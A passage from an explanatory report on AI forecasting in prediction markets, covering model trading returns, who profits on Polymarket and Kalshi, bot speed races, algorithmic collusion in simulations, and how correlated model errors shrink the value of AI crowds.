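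Another benchmark, *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), tested a model that had to place its own trades. It replayed four Kalshi events, with fees, and gave each trading program $1,000 per event. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, lost 2.77% of its money. A program that traded at random lost only 0.13%, mainly because it traded so little. Per contract, it lost about 6 cents, compared with about 5 for GPT-4.1 nano. A simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises gained 1.67%, almost all of it on one Bitcoin event. Four events are far too few to rank the programs, and GPT-4.1 nano was already well behind the best models in January 2026.

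Newer models have done better. Gu and colleagues first report results for twelve models, each using whichever of three proportional betting rules worked best for it. Ten of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost between 4% and 13%. Gemini 3 gained 14.2% (standard error 8.8 points) and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 17.5% (standard error 7.2 points), so only the Opus gain is clearly distinguishable from luck.

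They then tested 18 combinations of newer models and prompts on 94,453 forecasts. The equal-bet returns here follow from the differences they report:

| Model | Return with equal bets | Return with bets in proportion to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (better of two prompts) | +8.6% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +2.2% | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.3% | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (best of three prompts) | +3.8% | +16.8% |
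| Grok 4.5 | −0.9% | −5.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3.5% | −6.8% |

Bet sizing made a large difference. Claude Fable 5's forecasts earned hardly anything with equal bets, but 29% with bets proportional to their disagreement with the market. For models without an edge, proportional betting made the losses worse. With proportional bets, six of the 18 combinations had returns with 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero. Five of those six also beat the market's Brier score. The sixth, GPT-5.5, had a slightly worse score but still made money from its disagreements with the market.

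These returns come from a simulation that assumes trades don't move prices. A Kalshi taker fee is never more than 7% of the stake, so it would not wipe out gains of 25% or more. Price impact might wipe them out if the largest disagreements were in markets with few contracts for sale.

In the same test, Kelly betting lost the entire bankroll with the forecasts of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, but multiplied it about thirteenfold with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is not a fair test of the Kelly criterion, because the paper's formula divides the gap between the forecast and the market price q by 1 − q even for bets on No, where the correct divisor is q. At a price of 95 cents and a forecast of 80%, the formula stakes three times the bankroll on No, while the correct stake is 16% of the bankroll.

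Gu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 trade with real money. For 26 days in April and May 2026, it ran a $200 account on Kalshi, checking prices every two hours and adjusting its positions as prices changed. It completed 236 orders in 129 markets and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

The trial shows that a program can make a profit after real spreads and fees, but it is too short to establish an edge. Fees came to $26.31, or about 1 cent per contract. The average order was for only 11 contracts, so the trial provides almost no evidence about price impact. Gu and colleagues describe it as a feasibility test. One of them, Nicole Kagan, works for Kalshi, which earns more in fees when people believe they can profit from trading there.

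### How much money an edge can make

The founder of an AI forecasting company told Scott Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Astral Codex Ten identifies the company as Preseen and describes the gain as 100,000-fold, though the figures imply about 57,000-fold. Alexander says he believes the founder but cites no trading records. People who lost money with similar systems would have had less reason to mention it.

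Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings. A trader who sized her bets by the Kelly criterion, paid Kalshi's taker fee, and always found 10-cent edges would need about 800 bets, or roughly four a day for seven months. With 2-cent edges, she would need almost 900,000. If the report is accurate, the system must have found prices that were wrong by much more than 2 cents, or avoided most of the fees.

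When Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again and reach $200 billion, the founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. For comparison, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi's total trading volume in the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion, including about $68 billion in parlays.

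A strategy's capacity is the most money it can put to work before its own trades remove its edge. A $35 account is far below that limit, so its owner can reinvest every gain and the account can grow exponentially. Most markets are too small for a $2 million account. If every 1,000 contracts a trader buys raise the price by 1 cent, a 10-cent edge is worth at most $500 before fees, whatever the size of her account. She would need 4,000 such markets to make another $2 million.

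AI raises this limit by searching more markets. Alexander notes that a skilled person may spend hours finding a mispriced contract and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. But other people can run the same search. The founder said that rivals with similar systems had begun competing for the opportunities that remained. When two systems reach the same estimate, the price has already moved by the time the slower one bets.

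## Who keeps the gains when AI trades on forecasts

The gains from AI forecasts may go to whoever has the fastest program or the most money, rather than to the best forecaster. Polymarket is the best place to look for evidence because it records every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can calculate what each account has won or lost.

### Who makes money on Polymarket

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyses 588 million trades worth $67 billion. Finance Magnates' *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds* reports that 2.4 million users made these trades. Edelstein's *Study* (2026) describes an earlier version of the paper. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* summarises his search, with three colleagues, for accounts that win persistently. LeCompte's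 *Wisdom of a Few?* (2026) gives more figures from that research.

Two other sources provide simpler counts. Silverman, Popper and Patino counted large winners and losers for Bloomberg in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) covers a sample of accounts over six weeks.

| Study | Period | Accounts | Result |
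|---|---|---|---|
| Akey and colleagues' earlier version, from Edelstein | Nov 2022 to Oct 2025 | 1.4 million | Top 1% of winners took 84.1% of gains; 70.8% of accounts lost |
| Akey and colleagues | Nov 2022 to Mar 2026 | 2.4 million | Top 1% of winners took 76.5% of gains; 69% of accounts lost |
| Gomez-Cram and co-authors | 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 million | 3.1% were skilled; they and the market makers (0.1%) took over 30% of profits |
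| Silverman and colleagues | Jan 2025 to Apr 2026 | 2 million | Over 100,000 lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as gained that much |
| Pew Research Center | 7 May to 19 June 2026 | 11,989 | 9% lost and 7% gained more than $1,000 |

The percentages differ partly because they have different denominators. Akey and colleagues' top 1% is 1% of the winners. If 31% of 2.4 million users made money, that is about 7,400 accounts, or 0.3% of all users. According to Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains*, The Washington Post described the same research as showing that 0.05% of users, which would be about 1,200 accounts, took most of the profits. Both statements can be true. Gomez-Cram's 3.1% is a share of all accounts, or about 54,000. He and his co-authors chose these accounts for skill, so many may have won only small amounts.

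The periods studied also affect the results. Akey and colleagues' newer version adds five months, which brought in a million more users and about 70% of all the money traded. Pew drew its accounts from recent trades in ten busy markets, and its six-week period gave losses little time to build up. It found that 56% of accounts lost money and that the typical account lost less than $2. At least one discrepancy has no obvious explanation. *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an Investments & Wealth Review discussion with three of Akey's co-authors, puts the share of users in profit at about 40%, which doesn't fit with 69% losing money.

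Concentrated profits don't prove that the winners are skilled. If a few people toss coins for $100,000 and everyone else tosses coins for $10, the few will collect nearly all the winnings and suffer nearly all the losses. On Polymarket, a few thousand people also account for most of the losses, according to the Washington Post. Akey and colleagues found that monthly results persist only modestly, and warn that even this persistence may reflect which accounts stay in the sample. Gomez-Cram and his co-authors found more persistence. LeCompte reports that 44% of the traders they classed as skilled still counted as skilled in later data, compared with only 3.1% of all accounts. But if skilled traders and market makers together took little more than 30% of the profits, most of the rest went to accounts that the researchers could not distinguish from lucky ones.

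None of these studies identifies which accounts use AI. In *Polymarket Users*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) published about 83 measurements for every account, and the ones they list describe how the account trades, not what software it runs. Silverman and colleagues count an account as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active, or has made 1,000 trades in total. This rule would include somebody who has placed three bets a day by hand since January 2025, but miss a language model that has made one carefully researched bet a day over the same period.

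### What automated traders live on

A trader can make money by forecasting better than the market price, by reacting to news before others do, or by making markets. Market making requires the least knowledge of the event. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the announcement, takers could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. A market maker on the other side of both trades would pay 68 cents for a No and 28 cents for a Yes, then collect $1 whatever the inflation figure was, for a profit of 4 cents. The risk is that only one of the two offers is accepted, by a trader who knows more about the likely figure than the market maker does.

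Most of the evidence on who wins points to market makers, the traders who post standing offers for others to accept. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders post these offers and unsuccessful ones accept them. In an earlier version of their paper, a user who only posted offers was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepted them, and the typical user had never posted one, according to Edelstein. Bürgi and colleagues also found that market makers on Kalshi earn more than the traders who accept their offers. But the income isn't safe, since Investments & Wealth Review reports that the biggest losers make markets too. Akey and colleagues think trading on inside information is unlikely to explain the largest winners.

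Silverman and colleagues found that the accounts they classed as bots made $131 million, while everybody else lost the same amount. Most of the gain went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000, and most bots lost money. They took their definition of a bot from the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova, who argues that bots don't win by forecasting. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises his study of 222 million trades, in which bots made $133 million despite picking the right side only 49.9% of the time. Ordinary traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money.

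These percentages are a poor measure of forecasting. Anyone can be right about 90% of the time by buying contracts that cost 90 cents. What counts is the win rate minus the average price, so bots that win 49.9% of the time and make money must have paid less than about 50 cents, and losing traders who win 51.3% of the time must have paid more than about 51. (This is approximate, because larger trades count for more in the profits.)

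Della Vedova attributes about 70% of the bots' advantage to timing. They bought on average more than eight days before a contract resolved, compared with about three days for casual traders. But buying early isn't profitable in itself. If a contract costs 50 cents and has a 50% chance of paying out a dollar, an early buyer pays a fair price, however far the price moves afterwards. The bots must either have recognised which early prices were wrong, which is a form of forecasting, or have traded with impatient people who accepted bad prices. Della Vedova found that no type of trader was more accurate than prices implied, which favours the second explanation. Still, the timing evidence doesn't justify a conclusion as strong as the one in his title, "execution, not information".

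Automated traders are most active where speed matters. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), which the data vendor wrote with AI tools, classifies an account as machine-run only if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between them. Of 2.3 million accounts, 12,685 qualified, and they made 63% of all trades. They accounted for 55% of the money in contracts with less than 15 minutes left to run and 16% in contracts with more than a week left.

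Speed does not guarantee a profit either. For contracts that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026, Bitquery found that machine-run accounts lost about $0.5 million before fees and $2.8 million after. About 34% finished ahead, compared with 38% of other accounts. Nine days of mostly short contracts are too few to overturn Bloomberg's sixteen-month result, but they fit its finding that most bots lose and a few hundred win a great deal.

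### The race for speed

The simplest form of trading on speed requires no forecast. If someone offers Yes at 47 cents and someone else offers No at 50, a program that buys both pays 97 cents for a guaranteed dollar. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) cites an estimate that traders made about $40 million from such inconsistencies on Polymarket in the year to April 2025.

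Other programs trade on prices from a faster market. Chepkova describes an account called 0x8dxd, which reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 within a month. It bought 15-minute contracts on cryptocurrency prices whenever Polymarket's prices lagged behind those on the large exchanges. By August, according to Bitquery, the account had made 4.8 million trades and paid $1.8 million in fees.

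Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, explain why such profits persist among equally fast competitors. Suppose a market maker is offering a bitcoin contract at 51 cents when a jump in the bitcoin price makes it worth 60. Ten equally fast programs see the jump at the same moment. The market maker's tries to withdraw the offer, and the other nine try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the market maker gets there first only one time in ten and otherwise loses 9 cents a contract. To cover these losses, she has to quote a wider gap between her buying and selling prices, and ordinary traders pay for it.

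Faster equipment doesn't end the competition for speed, because rivals buy it too. Budish and colleagues found that a typical price discrepancy between two securities that track the S&P 500 lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, while the profit from each discrepancy hardly changed. They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then execute them together at one price. Buyers would then have to compete on price instead of speed.

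A language model that spends minutes researching a question is too slow to win these trades, so the profits from speed go mainly to simpler programs. Few people who read market prices benefit from the speed either. A shipping company, for example, doesn't care whether a price updates a hundredth of a second earlier.

### Why a few firms might take most of the gains

Small margins favour large operators. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that users with more than 5,000 trades on Kalshi's election markets earned 1.5% on the money they traded, after fees. They were 0.2% of users and did 78.7% of the trading by value. Every less active group lost money, and those who traded only once lost 55.9%. A 1.5% return on $10,000 of trading is $150, which is little pay for the time it takes, but on $100 million it is $1.5 million.

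Fixed costs have a similar effect. A forecasting system that costs $100,000 a year to run and makes $20 in each market has to trade in 5,000 markets a year to break even. A firm that trades in that many also finds out quickly whether its edge is real, since a 2-cent edge takes about 2,500 bets to detect.

Making markets also takes capital, because standing offers tie up money. Pat Akey told Bloomberg that profitable traders generally have a clear strategy and money they can leave on the exchange. Finance Magnates reports that the top 1% of accounts supplied 72.8% of the $182 million deposited in Polymarket's contracts on one video-game tournament.

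*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that the top 1% of makers, the addresses that post offers, account for 84% of maker volume across the exchange. Individual markets look more competitive. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 600 of them and found that the typical one was as concentrated as a market with 32 equally large makers. In a tenth of the markets, the equivalent number was about eight or fewer, and in some obscure ones a few accounts did most of the market making. The two results are compatible if the same large makers operate in thousands of markets alongside many smaller makers. Both studies may understate concentration because one firm can run several accounts.

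Early access to a stronger model could be worth more than capital. In the simulations by Gu and colleagues, most of the older AI models lost money, but several newer ones made large gains in a later test. Someone who had one of the newer models a few months before everyone else would have competed mostly against losing models. AI companies have this early access to their own unreleased systems, but the Polymarket data can't show whether anyone uses it to trade.

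### What competition and fees take back

A trader with a better model may not keep that advantage for long. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best in Gu and colleagues' later test with proportional bets, is a general model that anyone can pay to use. Cheap models have not caught up yet. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, lost money in the same test. On ForecastBench, the best specialised system was also well ahead of models without special tuning in autumn 2026. If cheap models improve as quickly as the leading ones have, they will reach today's standard within months, but how long this will take is uncertain. Data protects a trader's advantage less on Polymarket than in most financial markets, because anyone can download the full record of trades.

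Rivals who reach the same forecast reduce each other's profits quickly. In this example, a contract costs 50 cents and several traders know that the true chance is 56%. The price rises by 1 cent for every 1,000 contracts they buy in total, and all of them pay the final price. If each trader buys the amount that is best for her, given what the others buy, the results are:

| Traders who know | Contracts bought in total | Final price (cents) | Profit each | Combined profit |
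|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 53 | $90 | $90 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 54 | $40 | $80 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 55 | $10 | $50 |
| 11 | 5,500 | 55.5 | $2.50 | $27.50 |

A single trader limits her buying to keep the price low, so the price reflects only half of what she knows. With 11 traders, the price comes within half a cent of the true chance and their combined profit falls by more than two thirds. Competition moves the benefit of the forecast from the traders to the people who read the price.

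A company selling this forecast could charge one exclusive customer up to $90, or five customers up to $10 each. If nobody else could match its forecasts, it would earn more by selling to a single customer or trading on them itself. Companies that sell general models to everyone can't charge that much for a trading edge, because their customers compete it away.

The exchange is better placed, since it earns a fee whoever wins. Bitquery puts Polymarket's fees at $346 million between September 2025 and mid-August 2026, or about 1% of the money traded. That is more than twice the $131 million that the bots in Bloomberg's analysis made in the sixteen months to April 2026. The periods differ, and the $131 million is net of the losing bots' losses, so the winning bots made more. Competition from other exchanges limits how far fees can rise.

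Automated traders also show some sign of turnover. Bitquery's ten largest machine-run accounts did only about a sixth of the trading by such accounts, and a typical one had operated for four months. The supply of losing traders is also hard to sustain, as it is in poker. Fewer than 4% of the accounts that joined in February were still trading six months later.

Profits from forecasting alone look the least secure, because a rival needs only a similar model to compete for them. Profits from market making and speed also depend on capital and equipment, so those profits are more likely to stay with a few firms.

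### Trading programs that learn not to compete

Several firms can stay in a market without competing hard. If the two traders in the example each bought 1,500 contracts instead of 2,000, the price would stop at 53 cents and each would make $45 instead of $40. Traders who agreed to do this would be colluding. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning programs can end up restricting their trades in this way without agreement or communication.

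In the simulated market, an asset gets a new value in each round, and a few informed traders know what it is. Noise traders place random orders, and another group of investors responds to the price without knowing the value. A market maker sets one price for everyone, balancing the cost of holding the asset against the error in the price. The informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of how profitable every possible order has been in each situation, tries different orders, and updates the table after every round. Its only inputs are the current value and the previous round's value and price.

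The programs earned more than competition would allow, in two ways. The first, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial intelligence", relies on punishment. In the two-trader example, if one trader buys 2,250 contracts while the other buys 1,500, she makes about $51 instead of $45. But the price rises to 53.75 cents, which reveals her extra buying, and the other trader goes back to buying 2,000 in later rounds. She gains about $6 once, then earns $5 less than before in every later round. The programs in the simulation learned a similar pattern, trading aggressively after the price moved too far from its usual level.

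This kind of punishment works only if noise traders don't move the price much, because otherwise nobody can tell a rival's large order from a random one. It also fails if prices are already efficient. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders couldn't sustain it in either case. In their 2024 version, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe a paradox in which informative prices make it easier for the programs to monitor each other. This strengthens the collusion, which in turn makes prices less informative.

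When noise is high or prices are efficient, the programs trade cautiously for another reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order makes $4,000 half the time and loses $2,000 the other half, for an average of $1,000, while a small order reliably makes $800. A program that loses on its first large order rates large orders as a bad choice and switches to small ones, so it rarely gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. A program that wins the first time keeps placing large orders, and its estimate gradually falls towards the true average. Because only the underestimates tend to last, all the programs learn to trade too cautiously, and their shared caution raises their profits at the noise traders' expense.

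More noise weakens collusion that depends on punishment but strengthens collusion that comes from faulty learning. A regulator trying to discourage one kind might therefore encourage the other. Under both kinds of collusion, prices reflect less of what the informed traders know.

Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and several of its assumptions make collusion easier. For example, all the programs use the same algorithm with the same settings. They argue that real traders might also end up with similar algorithms, because many build on similar underlying models, and because anyone who adopted a better algorithm would start a race that wiped out everyone's profits. The second argument is weak because each firm gains from upgrading first. That is why high-speed traders kept buying faster equipment even though the race made them no better off as a group.

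Punishment also works better with fewer informed traders. A typical Polymarket contract has dozens of active market makers, though some obscure contracts have only a few. Unlike the simulated programs, which learn by trial and error which orders are profitable, AI forecasters estimate probabilities from news and other evidence. An election contract also settles only once, so there is no later round in which to punish anyone.

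The closest real match is probably the five-minute bitcoin contract. Polymarket can settle 288 of them a day, many of the same programs trade in contract after contract, and each program can see the bitcoin price that will decide the outcome. The profit studies wouldn't reveal collusion there, because they measure how much each account won, not how much more it could have bought.

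## Similar models, similar mistakes

When eleven traders knew that a 50-cent contract had a 56% chance of paying out, their buying raised the price to 55.5 cents. Suppose the true chance was 50%, but all eleven got the 56% estimate from the same AI model. They would make the same trades and move the price from the correct 50 cents to 55.5 cents. Anyone reading the price would think eleven people had reached that estimate independently, although it came from a single model.

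### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

A crowd's average forecast is more accurate than a typical member's only because the members disagree. Averaging cancels mistakes in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove mistakes the members share, however many forecasts are included.

Suppose N forecasters are equally good, so that each one's error has the same variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

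s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of n independent forecasters would have an error variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters,

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With 100 forecasters and r = 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about 2. However many more join, the group can never be worth more than 1/r:

| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Any number |
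|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Adding one forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the group's can therefore help more than adding a hundred similar ones. For the 100 forecasters with r = 0.5, adding another 100 like them would cut the variance of the average error by half a percent. Adding one equally skilled forecaster with unrelated errors would cut it by a third if her forecast got a third of the weight. In a simple average of 101 forecasts, she would get 1% of the weight and make little difference.

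### Mistakes shared across developers

Using models from several companies may do little to solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro equates the three models to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but at that average correlation, 1.3 is the ceiling for any number of models. The formula for the effective number of independent forecasters gives 1.2 for three.

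These correlations overstate how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro measured an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and outcomes depend partly on luck. Two perfect forecasters of coin tosses would both say 50% and always miss by 50 points in the same direction, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither had made a mistake.

Treating the Metaculus crowd's forecast as the best available probability gives a rough correction for luck. The crowd's Brier score was 0.084 and the models' averaged 0.175, so by this standard nearly half of the models' squared error was luck. Removing it leaves a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between the models' errors, so three models from three companies are still worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

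All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. A constant bias like this doesn't affect the correlation, and averaging the forecasts can't remove it. But the models were at a disadvantage in this test, because they had no search tools and had to reply with only a number. All three are also now well behind the best models.

Nine newer and more varied models did somewhat better on another task. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) had models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if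 their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. A crowd of models can still become more accurate as its members improve, even if their errors become more correlated. If the typical error halves while the correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the error variance of a very large crowd falls by half, although the crowd's advantage over a single member shrinks.

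*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on forecasting. The researchers gave five models the same research on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and looked for the best combination of five forecasts. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, so the models' errors were not independent. If they had been, the best combination would have used the most accurate models, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves. The best combination used two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

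Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower than the best team with it, on a scale where constant 50% forecasts get 0 and perfect ones get 100. Dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because each could substitute for the other. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, compared 101 teams on the same 113 questions but gave no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are unreliable. They regard only the ranking as robust.

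### A market made of copies

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested what happens when the traders in a market are copies of one model. Their market had an automated market maker that used the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold q₁ shares in one answer and q₂ in the other, the rule computes

C = 100 × ln(exp(q₁/100) + exp(q₂/100)),

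and a buyer pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. Moving the price from 50 to 60 cents, for example, takes about 41 shares and costs $22.

Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, began with $100 each and traded in turn for three rounds on each of 50 questions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Each copy chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the price, the copy spent a share of its money equal to the difference.

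Under this rule, agreement between copies raises the price. A copy that is 95% confident of an answer priced at 50 cents spends $45 and raises the price to 68 cents. A second copy with the same confidence spends $27 and raises it to 76 cents, although it has no evidence that the first one lacked.

The ten copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, and other runs of the ten-copy market reached 68.0% and 70.4%. The safer conclusion is that the other nine copies didn't improve accuracy. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies were no more accurate.

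Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which a model learns to favour the kind of answer that people or a scoring program preferred. They compared versions of the same model before and after this step:

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
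| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3 version, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton result is the least informative, because a model that is right 54% of the time is mostly guessing, and random guesses are uncorrelated. The Tulu results are good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model agree more, but not that it makes models from different companies agree, since each comparison was between copies of one model. Not all the lost variety was useful. When a model answers more randomly, its copies' errors are less correlated, but averaging the copies mainly recovers the model's usual answer.

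Mixing models lowered the correlation between agents more than giving copies of one model different roles. Across four model families, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, so mixing models raises the value of ten agents from 1.4 independent forecasters to 2.2. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

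The experiment is weak evidence of how large the problem is on Kalshi or Polymarket. Trivia questions have known answers, so the agents had no news to find, and questions about misconceptions are designed to catch models making the same mistakes. Most of the models were small. The agents were nearly always 90% to 100% confident, and the fixed betting rule didn't let them reconsider how much to stake when the market price differed from their forecasts. A real trader who notices that everyone else is using the same model can bet against its known mistakes.

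### When each trader holds part of the answer

The copies of Llama all had the same knowledge, but a market is supposed to combine what different people know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three AI traders separate pieces of an answer and checked whether the price reflected all of them. Three facts, such as whether sales in a certain country would pass 1 million, determined whether a contract on a company's profits paid out. Each fact was equally likely to be Yes or No. The traders knew the payout rule, but each saw only some of the facts. They took turns trading with a market maker like the one in Begin and colleagues' experiment.

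In the first three versions, each trader saw one fact. In the hardest, each saw the two facts that belonged to the others. The table shows how perfect reasoners would move the price, and the median final price of the correct outcome, which would be $1 if the market had combined everything:

| Version | Contract pays if | True facts | Ideal price of Yes after each trader (cents) | Median price of the correct outcome |
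|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 75, 100, 100 | nearly $1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 25, 50, 0 | nearly $1 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 25, 50, 100 | $0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 50, 50, 0 | $0.50 |

The hard version is difficult because good news can lower the price. The market opened at 30, 50 or 70 cents. A first trader who sees a Yes should put the chance of three Yeses at 25% and sell. The second trader has to realise that the lower price is good news, since a No would have sent it to zero.

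In the very hard version, the third trader has to learn from a price that doesn't move. She sees two Yes facts and has to work out the third. If it were No, the second trader would have seen one Yes and one No. He would have inferred from the first trader's price of 50 cents that the fact he couldn't see was Yes, and he would have pushed the price to $1. He left it at 50 cents, so the third fact must be Yes too, and the contract is worthless. In the median market, the traders never made that last inference.

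Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models. About a fifth of the markets had very large errors, which made the average results much worse than the medians. Letting the traders exchange messages didn't help, nor did adding rounds of trading or giving them a summary of earlier markets. In April 2026 he added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models combined the facts more often in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. There, prices stayed near 50 cents instead of being confidently wrong, which is still an improvement for someone relying on them.

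Different information is therefore not enough if other traders can't infer it from the price. People struggle with this too. In experiments cited by Galanis, most people managed no more than two steps of this kind of reasoning. Galanis also cites Page and Siemroth's study of 664 experimental markets, where prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information. But real contracts rarely depend on a logic puzzle, so the easier versions may be closer to ordinary trading.

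### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

The Metaculus tournaments test a large and varied group of AI forecasters. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the ten best bots trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08. If every event had a 50% chance and the professionals forecast 50%, a bot would have to forecast 73% every time to do as badly as the full team.

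The same thing happened in spring. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the bots that joined later.

Weak members and correlated mistakes must both contribute to the decline. If all the bots were equally good and equally correlated, a bigger team would stop improving but wouldn't get worse. Weak members wouldn't cause the decline on their own, because independent mistakes cancel out even when they are large.

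Suppose ten strong bots typically miss the true probability by 5 points, and 264 weak ones by 15. If all their errors were independent, the average of the ten would miss by 1.6 points and the average of all 274 by only 0.9. With a correlation of 0.5, the ten would miss by about 4 points and the 274 by about 10. The large team does worse only because the weak bots make the same mistakes. (Metaculus's use of medians limits the damage from a few wild forecasts but not from a weak majority.)

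The weak bots were likely to be similar, because in spring Metaculus itself ran more than a third of the 173 bots, using different models but the same prompt. Published results don't include the correlation between the bots' errors, so it isn't known how much weakness and similarity each contributed.

### Human crowds share mistakes too

People read the same newspapers and copy each other, so an AI crowd should be compared with a real human crowd, not with a hundred independent people. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. Even at 0.1, a crowd of any size is worth at most ten independent people. These figures come from other research, and Spiro did not calculate the correlation for individual people on the 568 questions, so the gap between 0.2 and 0.77 is not a fair measure of the difference.

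Kohli compared people and models on the same items. The human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of items, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But Kohli defined the right answer as the one most annotators chose, so if most people misread a sentence, their shared mistake was counted as correct.

Some expert forecasts are also highly correlated. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models that forecast infectious diseases. Their combined forecast had 66% as much error as a forecast of no change, and the best single model had 67%.

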